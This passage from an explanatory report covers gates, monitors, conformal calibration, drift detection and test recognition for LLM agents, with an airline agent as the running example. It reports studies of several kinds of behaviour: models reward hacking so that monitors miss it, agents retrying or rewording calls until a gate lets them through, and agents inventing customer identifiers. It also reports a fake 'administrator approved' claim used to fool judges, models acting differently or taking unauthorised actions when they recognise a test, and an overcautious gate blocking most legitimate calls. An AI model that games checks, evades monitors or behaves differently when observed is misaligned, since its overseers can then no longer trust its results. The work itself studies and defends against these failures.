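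Some of the damage is reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar and colleagues studied a model that, after training under pressure from a monitor, hacked in 86.3% of its outputs. The monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks. They then trained the model further without feedback from the monitor, rewarding informative reasoning and limiting other changes in its behaviour. Hacking fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining hacks. Because the monitor still missed most hacks, this model would need an additional check.

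### When reuse costs nothing

These results concern measures that only approximate the requirement. Suppose an agent must not pay out more than $500 a day, and the check adds up the day's payments before allowing another. This check measures the requirement itself, so the error in the equation above is zero. An agent that learns to satisfy the check learns to stay under the cap, which is what the company wanted. The company can therefore use the same rule in training, in testing and as the gate, just as engineers can leave a shield on after training with it.

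The rule has to match the requirement exactly, though. For example, a $500 limit on each payment does not limit the day's total. The running total must also be correct and include every way the agent can pay. A perfect score on the cap does not show whether the payments went to the right people.

Reusing the rule is also different from reusing the test cases. If a developer adjusts the agent until it stays under the cap in 50 particular conversations, it may still try to exceed the cap in a new one. The gate will stop it, so the requirement holds, but the gate will intervene more often and refuse more customers than the test results suggested.

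Many checks are exact in some parts and approximate in others. The airline's gate can determine from the database whether a customer booked within the last 24 hours, but its insurance clause is only approximate because it ignores the reason for cancelling. If the airline trained its agent to get calls past this gate, the training would reward some forbidden cancellations. Wahi's system also separates the two kinds of check. It applies fixed rules where it can and uses an LLM judge for the rest, and the judge cannot approve anything the rules have rejected.

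### What it costs to keep some evidence independent

Where a company has to rely on a proxy or a fallible judge, it can keep some evidence out of the process that shapes the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends varied measures, evaluations that play no part in training or selection, and regular human spot-checks. These remedies address different problems:

| Option | Detects overfitting to the test cases? | Detects the first judge's blind spots? | Main cost |
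|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, same judge | Yes | No | A supply of new cases |
| Same cases, separate judge | No | Only those it does not share | A second judge, and people to settle disagreements |
| Held-out evaluation with new cases and a separate check | Yes | Only those it does not share | Both of the above, and a limited number of uses |
| Human audit of live traces | Yes | Yes, except mistakes that people also make | Skilled reviewers' time |

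Zhou and Tao's monitors gave low scores to newly generated outputs, so new cases alone would not have helped. They needed a different kind of check, which they got by running the code on further tests.

A company that applies one requirement through two separate judges has to measure how often both make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels. Suppose each judge misses 10% of violations. Out of 100 labelled violations, both should miss about one if their errors are independent, and about six if their errors are as correlated as those of the three leading models. Even a test this small requires someone to find and label 100 violations. The company also has to pay for both judges and investigate each time they disagree.

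A held-out evaluation costs less to run, but once the developer uses its failures to repair the agent, those cases become part of the tuning data and need replacing. Keeping the cases secret from the people who build the agent slows repairs, because they learn that something is wrong but not what.

A human audit should include a random sample of the traces that the automatic check passed, because reviewing only the traces it flagged would not uncover the violations it missed. If violations are rare, the sample must be large. If reviewers find none in 300 traces, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 clean traces, or 250 hours of work at five minutes each. People also make mistakes and disagree, as Im's two annotators often did. If the developer retrains the agent on the traces that the reviewers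 rejected, the next audit needs a fresh sample.

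## Does a tested gate still work once the agent reacts to it?

Developers often measure a gate's error rates on a fixed set of actions, such as recorded tool calls that people have labelled. In deployment, the agent may react to a block by repeating the call, rewording it, trying another route or giving up, and its reaction determines which actions the gate judges next. Error rates from fixed examples can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in a live conversation.

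### How retries multiply a small error rate

Suppose an airline's gate is an LLM judge that wrongly allows 5% of forbidden calls. If the agent proposes ten different forbidden calls and stops at the first one the gate allows, the chance that one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 50 calls, it is 0.92. Wan and colleagues, who give these figures, point out that the agent doesn't have to be trying to defeat the gate. Many planners propose something else after a rejection.

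The figures assume that the gate's errors on different calls are independent. If the errors always coincide, ten tries are no riskier than one, but if they never coincide, an agent gets through half the time with ten tries and every time with 20. An LLM judge probably falls in between. Im's judge rarely changed its verdict on the same episode, so an agent would gain little by repeating an identical call. It might gain more by trying a new explanation or a different route to the refund.

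Retries also make an approval less trustworthy. Let p be the share of the agent's proposals that are legitimate and f the share of forbidden proposals that the gate allows. If the gate allows every legitimate call, then

share of approved calls that are forbidden = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

If a gate approves every legitimate proposal and 5% of illegitimate ones (f = 5%), about 5% of approved calls are illegitimate when half the proposals are legitimate, but 49% are when only one in 20 is. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same effect in mathematics problems, where the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes a checker, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that a checker's false approvals limit accuracy no matter how often the model tries. In the example with one legitimate proposal in 20, an agent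 with unlimited retries would always get a call approved eventually, but that call would be legitimate only 51% of the time.

### Certifying a set of actions at once

Wan and colleagues address this by changing what the error rate measures. The gate computes the full set of actions it would allow in the current situation, and the error rate is the chance that this set contains at least one bad action. If that chance is 5%, it stays at 5% however many proposals the agent makes, because the agent can only execute actions from the set.

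Suppose a customer has three reservations and the database shows that only one is eligible for cancellation. The set of allowed actions then contains one cancellation. The gate will block the other two however often the agent proposes them and whatever explanation it gives. The remaining risk is that the set is wrong, for example because the database is out of date. If the gate can only test actions one by one, the airline can divide the error rate among them. Testing each of 50 possible actions at 0.1% keeps the total error rate at or below 5%, but the stricter test will also block more legitimate actions.

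The first part of Wan and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that this is the right quantity to control. For the worst possible agent, which knows the true situation and the gate's set, the chance of executing a bad proposal at a given step equals the chance that the set contains one. This is because every executed proposal comes from the set, and this agent picks a bad one whenever the set contains one.

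The second part covers a run of T decisions:

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here αₜ is an upper limit on the chance that the set contains a bad action at decision t, and η is an upper limit on the chance that the advance safety argument for the system fails. The bound depends on three main assumptions:

- **No bypass.** The agent has no other route to the actuator, the mechanism that carries out actions. A proposal outside the set triggers the fallback, and the agent cannot talk its way into a larger set.
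- **A certified fallback.** Engineers have shown in advance that the system stays safe if it executes only good actions and otherwise hands over to the fallback.
- **Limits that hold for any agent.** Each αₜ must be valid whatever agent is running and whatever situation it has brought about.

For example, if each of 20 decisions has an αₜ of 0.1% and η is 0.5%, the chance of a violation is at most 2.5%.

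Replacing the model does not change this bound, because no term in it depends on how likely the agent is to propose anything. A worse model will trigger the fallback more often and complete fewer tasks, but it cannot exceed the bound, even if it retries endlessly or deliberately looks for the gate's mistakes.

These assumptions are hard to meet with an LLM agent. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the agent reports high confidence, which any agent can exploit by always reporting high confidence. A judge that reads the agent's justification for a call may have a milder form of the same weakness. Measuring the judge's errors on one agent's conversations also does not establish the limits αₜ, because a different agent may create situations that did not occur in those conversations.

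Fixed rules make the assumptions easier to meet. If the gate calculates the set by fixed rules that are correct for the known state, the calculation adds no statistical risk. The remaining risk is that the gate's information is wrong. The company still needs a certified fallback, which few LLM agents have.

### When blocking changes the next proposal

A developer using a fallible judge usually has to choose between fewer misses and fewer false blocks. Ray distinguishes this trade-off on fixed data from the trade-off in a live system, where blocking changes what the agent proposes next.

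On fixed data, the judge gives each proposal a risk score, and the gate blocks proposals that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. For any given miss rate, Ray's Theorem 2 gives the lowest false-block rate that any rule using the same information can achieve. The curve of these lowest rates exactly describes the trade-off for a single decision, provided that the gate does not influence the proposals it receives.

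Ray gives a small retry example in which the curve is misleading. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score and 60% a low one. Of the high-scoring proposals, 80% are violations, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A gate that blocks high-scoring proposals therefore lets a violation through on the first proposal in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of episodes.

However, a blocked agent makes a second proposal, which the gate allows because it always gets a low score. If the first proposal scored high, the second is a violation 60% of the time. This adds violations in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of episodes. In total, 36% of episodes contain a violation, three times the 12% estimated from first proposals alone.

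A gate can do better if it keeps track of what it has just blocked and blocks the next proposal more readily. When each gate is set to reduce the risk to 5%, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 legitimate proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

Recordings made without a gate cannot show how an agent will react to one. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically until a gate blocks something. One then stops safely, while the other may propose a new violation. Their ungated recordings and judge scores are the same, so a developer cannot tell from this data which system they have. To find out, the developer has to run the agent with the gate on.

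Ray did this with a small open-weight agent (Qwen2.5 7B) on AgentDojo, the collection of planted instructions, running 949 episodes for each setting. Two language models of different sizes served as gates, each with its own threshold:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

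The 3B gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls, harmful or not. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate's reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

Ray also compared matched episodes with and without a gate in the three groups of tasks where attacks sometimes worked. In the 3B gate comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. For the 7B gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to agents taking a different path after a block. Some may instead reflect ordinary variation between runs, since the number of successful attacks without a gate also changed when Ray repeated the experiment.

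### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way to set a gate's threshold so that its miss rate has a guaranteed limit. It needs no assumption about how the judge's scores are distributed. For a single decision and a target miss rate δ, it works as follows:

1. The developer collects n examples of violations, and the judge scores each one.
2. The developer calculates k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down.
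3. The gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest example.

With 39 examples and δ = 10%, k is 4. If the next violation comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of landing in the lowest four, where the gate might miss it. For an episode with H decisions, Ray sets the target for each decision to δ/H, so the chance of missing any violation in the episode is at most δ.

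The guarantee limits only missed violations, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it. Calibration produces such a gate when examples are scarce. With 15 examples and δ = 5%, k rounds down to 0 and no threshold is safe enough, so the gate blocks every action. This happened to all 23 judges that Ray calibrated on AgentDojo at a 5% target. At 10%, a gate using Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. An airline that wants a 5% limit over 20 decisions would need 399 examples of violations before this method allowed any action. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing the limit by H, but the calibration episodes must then resemble those in deployment.

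The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration samples, and it requires future violations to resemble the examples. A call that the agent rewords after the gate blocks it may not resemble them. In a separate test, Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. The claim was a deliberate attack, but an agent that adds reassuring reasons after a refusal could unintentionally have a similar effect.

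### Many blocks and almost no safe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how well agents recover after a block. They used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and compared three designs:

- a plain agent that calls tools directly
- Triad, in which a language model plans a step, proposes an action and then checks the proposal for general mistakes
- Triad-Safety, which also gives the checking stage explicit policy rules, such as those on authentication.

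A single model, either GPT-OSS-20B or the smaller GLM-4-9B, filled all the roles. When the checker rejected a proposal, the agent received the reason and could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the system ran the last proposal anyway. Running each of the 165 tasks three times per model and design gave 2,970 episodes. The table shows the success rate followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and domain | Plain agent | Triad | Triad-Safety |
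|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, even though the checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals (for GPT-OSS-20B in retail). The checker did not cause the low safe success, since the plain agents' rates were no higher.

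The high interception rate is probably misleading because the checker and the final audit looked for different things. Over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved invented data, mostly customer or order identifiers. In one episode with the plain agent, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. Triad-Safety's checker might well have allowed the same call, since its prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity.

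Agents recovered poorly after a block. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of airline tasks after at least one rejection. Sah and colleagues also report almost no recovery from safety rejections in retail, but for this model that finding is based on only three cases. Across both designs with a checker, even episodes without a rejection or a tool error succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with rejections only and 7.7% for those with both.

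Allowing more retries would probably not have helped. Only 28 episodes reached three rejections in a row, and one of those succeeded. In the stuck episodes, the checker gave the same reason all three times. The checked designs also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the plain agent, which is the "tax" in the title.

### Fixed rules that raised task success

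*Reason Less, Verify More* describes a gate that improved agents' results on τ²-bench's airline tasks. It has four fixed rules, which check whether

- the reservation is eligible for cancellation
- a baggage change follows the allowance
- the number of passengers stays the same
- the agent has read the record it is about to change.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gate raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The chance of succeeding on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, the gate raised task success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

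Most of the improvement for GPT-4o mini came from tasks in which the gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one of these tasks, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 runs, while those without it succeeded at most once in 16. The rule uses the booking date in the database, so what the customer says cannot change the gate's decision.

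All 161 blocks by the cancellation rule were correct, but 40 of the 42 blocks by the baggage rule were wrong. Even after a correct block, the agent did not always recover. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

The two studies differ in several ways that affect their results:

| | *The Verifier Tax* | *Reason Less, Verify More* |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The agent's own model with a different prompt | Four fixed rules |
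| Main evidence | Text, including the agent's plan | The proposed call and the database |
| After repeated blocks | The third rejected proposal runs | The gate keeps blocking |
| Main measure | Correct final database with no violation on the way | Benchmark's task score |

The choice of measure explains much of the contrast. An agent that makes a forbidden cancellation fails the benchmark as soon as the call runs, so blocking the call gives it another chance to pass. An agent that invents an identifier or skips a confirmation can still pass, so blocking that action removes an unsafe success. The agent then achieves a safe success only if it finds a way to complete the task within the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* does not report safe success, so the agent may have skipped required steps in some of the additional successes.

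A gate's effect also depends on the agent's tools. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden calls, and adding a gate changed the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the agent learns from a block

The message that accompanies a block can help the agent recover. *LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench with no gate, with a gate that reported only that the call had not run, and with a gate that also identified the broken rule and gave a hint. At least 33 forbidden calls changed data without a gate, and none did with either version of the gate.

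Task success was 72.7% without a gate, 68.9% when the gate gave a bare refusal and 70.9% when it gave an explanation. The explanation raised the share of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is still low, partly because the policy forbids some actions altogether. In those cases the best response is to refuse the customer's request, which this measure does not count as a recovery.

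In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), the gate also suggests a compliant next call and stops the agent from ending the task while required steps remain. On airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 mini's chance of succeeding on all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 55% to 64%, which is within the margin of error. The method does not yet apply to conversations with people, so a customer service agent could not use it.

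Some faults in a gate appear only when an agent has to work with it over several steps. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a draft retail rule that blocked tools until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two customer lookup tools that the agent needed for authentication. The rule would have stalled every conversation at the first step, but the system's own checks found the mistake before it went live.

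In an airline case from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's booking call failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking again. The gate blocked the retry because the first call had used up the confirmation, and the agent handed the customer to a human. Allowing only one call per confirmation protects customers from an agent that changes the details between attempts, but it also blocks retries that only correct a mistake. The airline would have to test with retries to learn how often that happens.

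### Testing the agent and the gate together

A pre-deployment test has to run the agent with the production gate in place if the results are to apply to the system customers will use. In the test, the gate should return the same messages as in production, allow the same number of retries and take the same action when they run out. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent that exhausts its retries triggers a permanent block and an alert to a human. Sah and colleagues' system instead runs the rejected proposal. Results from a test under one of these rules would be weak evidence about an agent deployed under the other.

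Developers should also run the same tasks without the gate, because a comparison shows which failures the gate prevents and which it causes. Kekatos and colleagues report four results together for their simulated evacuation agent: violations, completed deliveries, compliant deliveries after a refusal, and extra work. Enforcement cost their agent a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. For the airline, a similar report might contain:

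| Result | Why the airline needs it |
|---|---|
| Safe success rate, with and without the gate | It shows whether customers get what they are entitled to without a violation |
| Violations that still took effect | A high block rate can hide the ones that got through |
| Blocked calls and distinct blocked actions | An agent may propose one forbidden action many times |
| Legitimate actions blocked | A gate that blocks everything has no misses |
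| Outcomes after a block | The agent may recover, correctly refuse, hand over, loop or give up |
| Extra calls, time and cost | Retries use all three |

An agent can have many more blocked calls than distinct blocked actions. In *LEANGUARD*, one small model produced 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 distinct actions. A developer who saw only the first number would overestimate how many different prohibited actions the agent had tried.

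Evaluations should report safe success alongside the block rate because neither can substitute for the other. Sah and colleagues' checker intercepted 94% of one agent's non-compliant proposals, but the agent safely completed fewer than 1% of its tasks. Ray's 3B gate nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

These results are specific to a particular combination of agent and gate. Under Wan and colleagues' assumptions, a company can replace the model and keep its limit on violations, but the new model may respond to blocks differently. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the researchers chose their four rules using GPT-4o mini. When they applied the same rules to GPT-5.2, average success rose, but results worsened on three tasks in which the gate intervened.

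## How does a deployed agent drift from the one that was certified?

Even if a company tests its agent and gate together, the results describe the pair as it was that day. Drift is any later change in the agent, its environment, its requirements or its checks that makes those results less applicable. Some researchers use the word for changes within a single run. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes agents that refuse a harmful request and then begin to carry it out a few steps later. Testing before release can reveal that problem, unlike changes that happen afterwards.

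### Five things that can change

| What changes | Example with the airline agent | What the certificate still covers |
|---|---|---|
| The model or another component | The provider replaces the model with a newer version | What the gate's fixed rules block, but not the agent's success rate |
| Users and their requests | A storm brings thousands of cancellation requests in a day | The violation rate for each type of request, but not the overall rate |
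| The world between check and action | A booking passes the 24-hour limit while the customer is deciding | The cancellation, if the tested gate rechecks the booking as the write happens |
| The written policy | The airline shortens the 24-hour window to 12 hours | Compliance with the old policy only |
| The monitor | The provider updates the model behind an LLM judge that serves as the gate | The agent's behaviour without the gate, if the airline tested that too |

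A guarantee that holds for any agent, like Wan and colleagues', still applies after the model changes, but the airline has to measure the success rate again.

A change in the mix of requests can raise the violation rate even if the agent handles each request exactly as before. Suppose an airline's agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of baggage conversations and 5% of cancellation conversations. If 10% of conversations are about cancellations and the rest are about baggage, the overall rate is 0.59%. If a storm raises the share of cancellations to 50%, the overall rate rises to 2.55%. The airline could have predicted this increase from a certificate that listed the two rates separately, but not how the agent would handle a type of request that the tests left out.

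If the policy changes but the airline updates only the gate, the agent will keep trying to cancel 18-hour-old bookings, and the gate will block each attempt. The agent will then score lower against the old answer key because the cancellation never happened.

Drift in a monitor is easy to overlook because it can happen without the company changing anything. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o as an evaluator. An effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 but in none of the eight in June, although the researchers used the same procedure and the same dated version of the model. They infer that OpenAI changed the model without announcing it. This is only one case and the cause is unconfirmed, but an airline whose gate relies on a hosted model runs the same risk.

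### Comparing components instead of outputs

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a changed component can be detected by rerunning the tests and checking whether the answers get worse. Their benchmark, DIB-Bench, compares an original agent with six altered versions. Each altered version changes one component: the model, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tools, the retrieved documents, the supporting software or the program that processes the output. All seven versions attempted the same 120 tasks with three pairs of models and three random seeds, which gave 7,560 scored outputs.

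| Evaluator | Original agent's outputs accepted | Altered agents' outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Stricter fixed rules | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |

These percentages are shares of outputs, so they do not mean that 94.1% of altered agents would pass a test suite. An altered agent can still give a correct answer, and a judge of quality is right to accept it. In one pair of models, the substitute scored higher than the model it replaced. The results show that output quality is a poor measure of whether the system has changed. Evaluators noticed an alteration mainly when a task happened to test the behaviour it affected.

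Su and colleagues also prove a limit on every test that uses only outputs. Let ε be the average difference between the two versions' outputs on the test inputs, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With N outputs,

(chance of an alarm if altered) − (chance of an alarm if unaltered) ≤ N × ε

If ε is 0.1% and the company checks 100 outputs, an alarm can be at most ten percentage points more likely for the altered agent than for the original. If ε is 0, no number of tests will detect the alteration. One altered agent made the same decisions as the original on all the ordinary tasks but still gave harmful outputs in response to 81% of a separate set of 58 requests.

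Comparing the components themselves avoids this limit. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes the hash. The company records each component's hash at certification and compares it with the hash of the component in service. In the main experiment, this comparison flagged every altered agent, identified the altered component and never flagged the original agent.

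The comparison covers only the components on the company's list. Su and colleagues raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0 to 0.7. This changed a third of the outputs, but the comparison missed it because temperature wasn't on the list. The comparison also flagged a reworded system prompt and a minor software update, although neither changed any of the agent's 120 decisions. Su and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review each mismatch and that evaluation reports state which components the comparison covers.

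An airline that calls a hosted model can't calculate the model file's hash, because the file is on someone else's servers. The provider's version name is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed, as the GPT-4o case suggests. Signed build records or hardware that confirms which software is running would be stronger, but the provider would have to supply them.

### Data that goes stale before the action

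Suppose a customer booked 23 hours and 50 minutes ago. The agent looks up the booking, finds that the customer may cancel it and asks for confirmation. The customer says yes 15 minutes later, after the 24-hour cancellation window has closed. No component has changed since certification, but the agent is about to act on a fact that is no longer true.

A gate could block any write that relies on data that has since changed, but many changes have nothing to do with the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting false blocks in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They tested 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job or granting someone a role, and changed something after the agent had read the data but before it wrote. Some changes made the action unsafe, such as a withdrawn approval, while others were harmless, such as a new entry in an audit field.

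With no guard, 45.5% of 3,520 scripted attempts ended in an unsafe write. Each of three guards reduced this to zero, but at very different costs:

| The guard blocks the write if | Harmless changes that led to a block (of 1,600) | All attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

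The researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, and the rate depends heavily on that mix, so the 80% is not an estimate for real companies. In a separate test with 16 programs writing to the database at once, a guard that watched the record wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

Rechecking the conditions works only if someone has listed them all. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not mention, such as a role that the agent grants after the approval has expired. The guard that rechecked conditions let all five through. The two other guards blocked three of them, because those hazards happened to change the record. Using these guards to protect against forgotten conditions therefore means accepting some of their false blocks.

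A guard that watches the booking record for changes would fail to stop the late cancellation, because the record doesn't change as the booking gets older. It would also block a valid cancellation if the customer had added a meal request in the meantime. A guard that recalculates the booking's age would get both cases right.

The data must also not change between the recheck and the write. When a program checked the conditions and then wrote to the database in a separate step, a change between the two steps produced as many unsafe writes as no check at all. The airline therefore needs to check the booking within the database operation that cancels it, or lock the booking until the operation finishes. A guard that checks for changes must also itself record which version of the data the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions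 led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number.

After an unsafe action was blocked, agents retried it 48.2% of the time if the message reported only a new version and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. This rate fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value.

### How many conversations reveal a higher violation rate?

If no component has changed, the airline has to detect drift by checking the agent's results. Suppose the agent's violation rate was 1% at certification and has since risen to 2%. The airline checks a batch of conversations and raises an alarm if the number of violations reaches a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

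| Conversations checked | Violations needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of an alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 300 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5% | 85% |

About 1,000 conversations are therefore enough if the airline knows the original rate was exactly 1%. If it has to estimate that rate from its tests, it needs about 1,800 conversations before the change and 1,800 after for an 80% chance of noticing the increase. The calculation also assumes that the monitor finds every violation. If it finds only half, the observed rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, and the number of conversations needed roughly doubles.

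An airline that repeats the check on every new batch of 1,000 will eventually get a false alarm. After 20 batches with no drift, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods for continuous monitoring, which look for when a stream of results changes.

One standard method of this kind, the cumulative sum, keeps a running score. To detect a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2%, it adds ln(0.02/0.01) ≈ 0.69 for each violation and subtracts ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 0.01 for each clean conversation, but never lets the score fall below zero. At the original rate, the score tends to fall back towards zero. At the doubled rate, it rises by about 0.004 per conversation on average, so it takes roughly 1,000 conversations to reach an alarm level of 4. A higher alarm level would cause fewer false alarms but take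 longer to detect a real rise.

The airline can detect the effects of a planned update more cheaply by giving the old and new versions the same stored requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring

D = share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes

where an outcome might be to answer, refuse, act or hand over to a human. Language models also vary from one run to the next, so some differences mean nothing. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts only differences beyond that ordinary variation as drift. If the two versions disagree on 8% of requests, but two runs of the old version already disagree on 6%, the update probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. D also misses any change within an outcome. If both versions cancel a booking but the new one cancels the wrong booking, D does not increase.

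The airline can check whether the monitor has drifted by rerunning it on stored traces with known correct labels. Without this check, the airline could mistake a stricter monitor for an agent that follows the rules less often.

### Models that recognise a test

A certified agent may behave differently in deployment even if nothing has changed since certification. If the model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour, the results describe only how it behaves when it believes it is being tested.

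Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own runs came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

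These OpenAI researchers propose using real conversations as tests instead. They take the opening of a recent conversation, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 rarely mistook the resulting conversations for tests. The researchers then compared their forecasts with the rates they measured after release:

- For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.
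- On the subset where they could compare it with a standard set of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.
- For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.
- The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned a habit of using the browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the production software. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that an airline should make its test harness match production before checking whether last month's customers resemble next month's.

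Agents are harder to simulate because a program has to invent the tools' responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% for the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so the difference may reflect the model as well as the simulation. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, so stated awareness probably does not explain the improvement.

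Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra stated awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of those rates of stated awareness and the short testing period. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

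Counting such statements misses models that recognise a test without writing about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares stated awareness in safety tests and in real use, but warns that silence is no evidence that a model is unaware. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 provides some evidence of unstated awareness, which researchers found using a program that translates the model's internal activations into text. In some transcripts, this text suggested that the model believed it was in a test, although it never said so and behaved well. In others, the model apparently believed the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in real use. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged these transcripts, and most came from an early version of the model, so they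 cannot show how common either pattern is.

More realistic tools make tests of ordinary tasks harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They gave models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, and most were right less than half the time. The models were better at recognising simulated sessions that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because the task itself looked suspicious. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may be better at this. Similarly, an airline could probably disguise a test involving a routine cancellation more easily than one that sets up an elaborate temptation to steal customer data.

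Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evaluations in which removing reasoning about being tested could make covert actions more common. The effect may depend on the model and on what the test offers it.

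A gate with fixed rules returns the same verdict on the same call and data whether or not the agent recognises a test. Test recognition does affect estimates of how often the agent will propose a violation. An airline needs these estimates most where it has no such gate.

### What should trigger a new evaluation?

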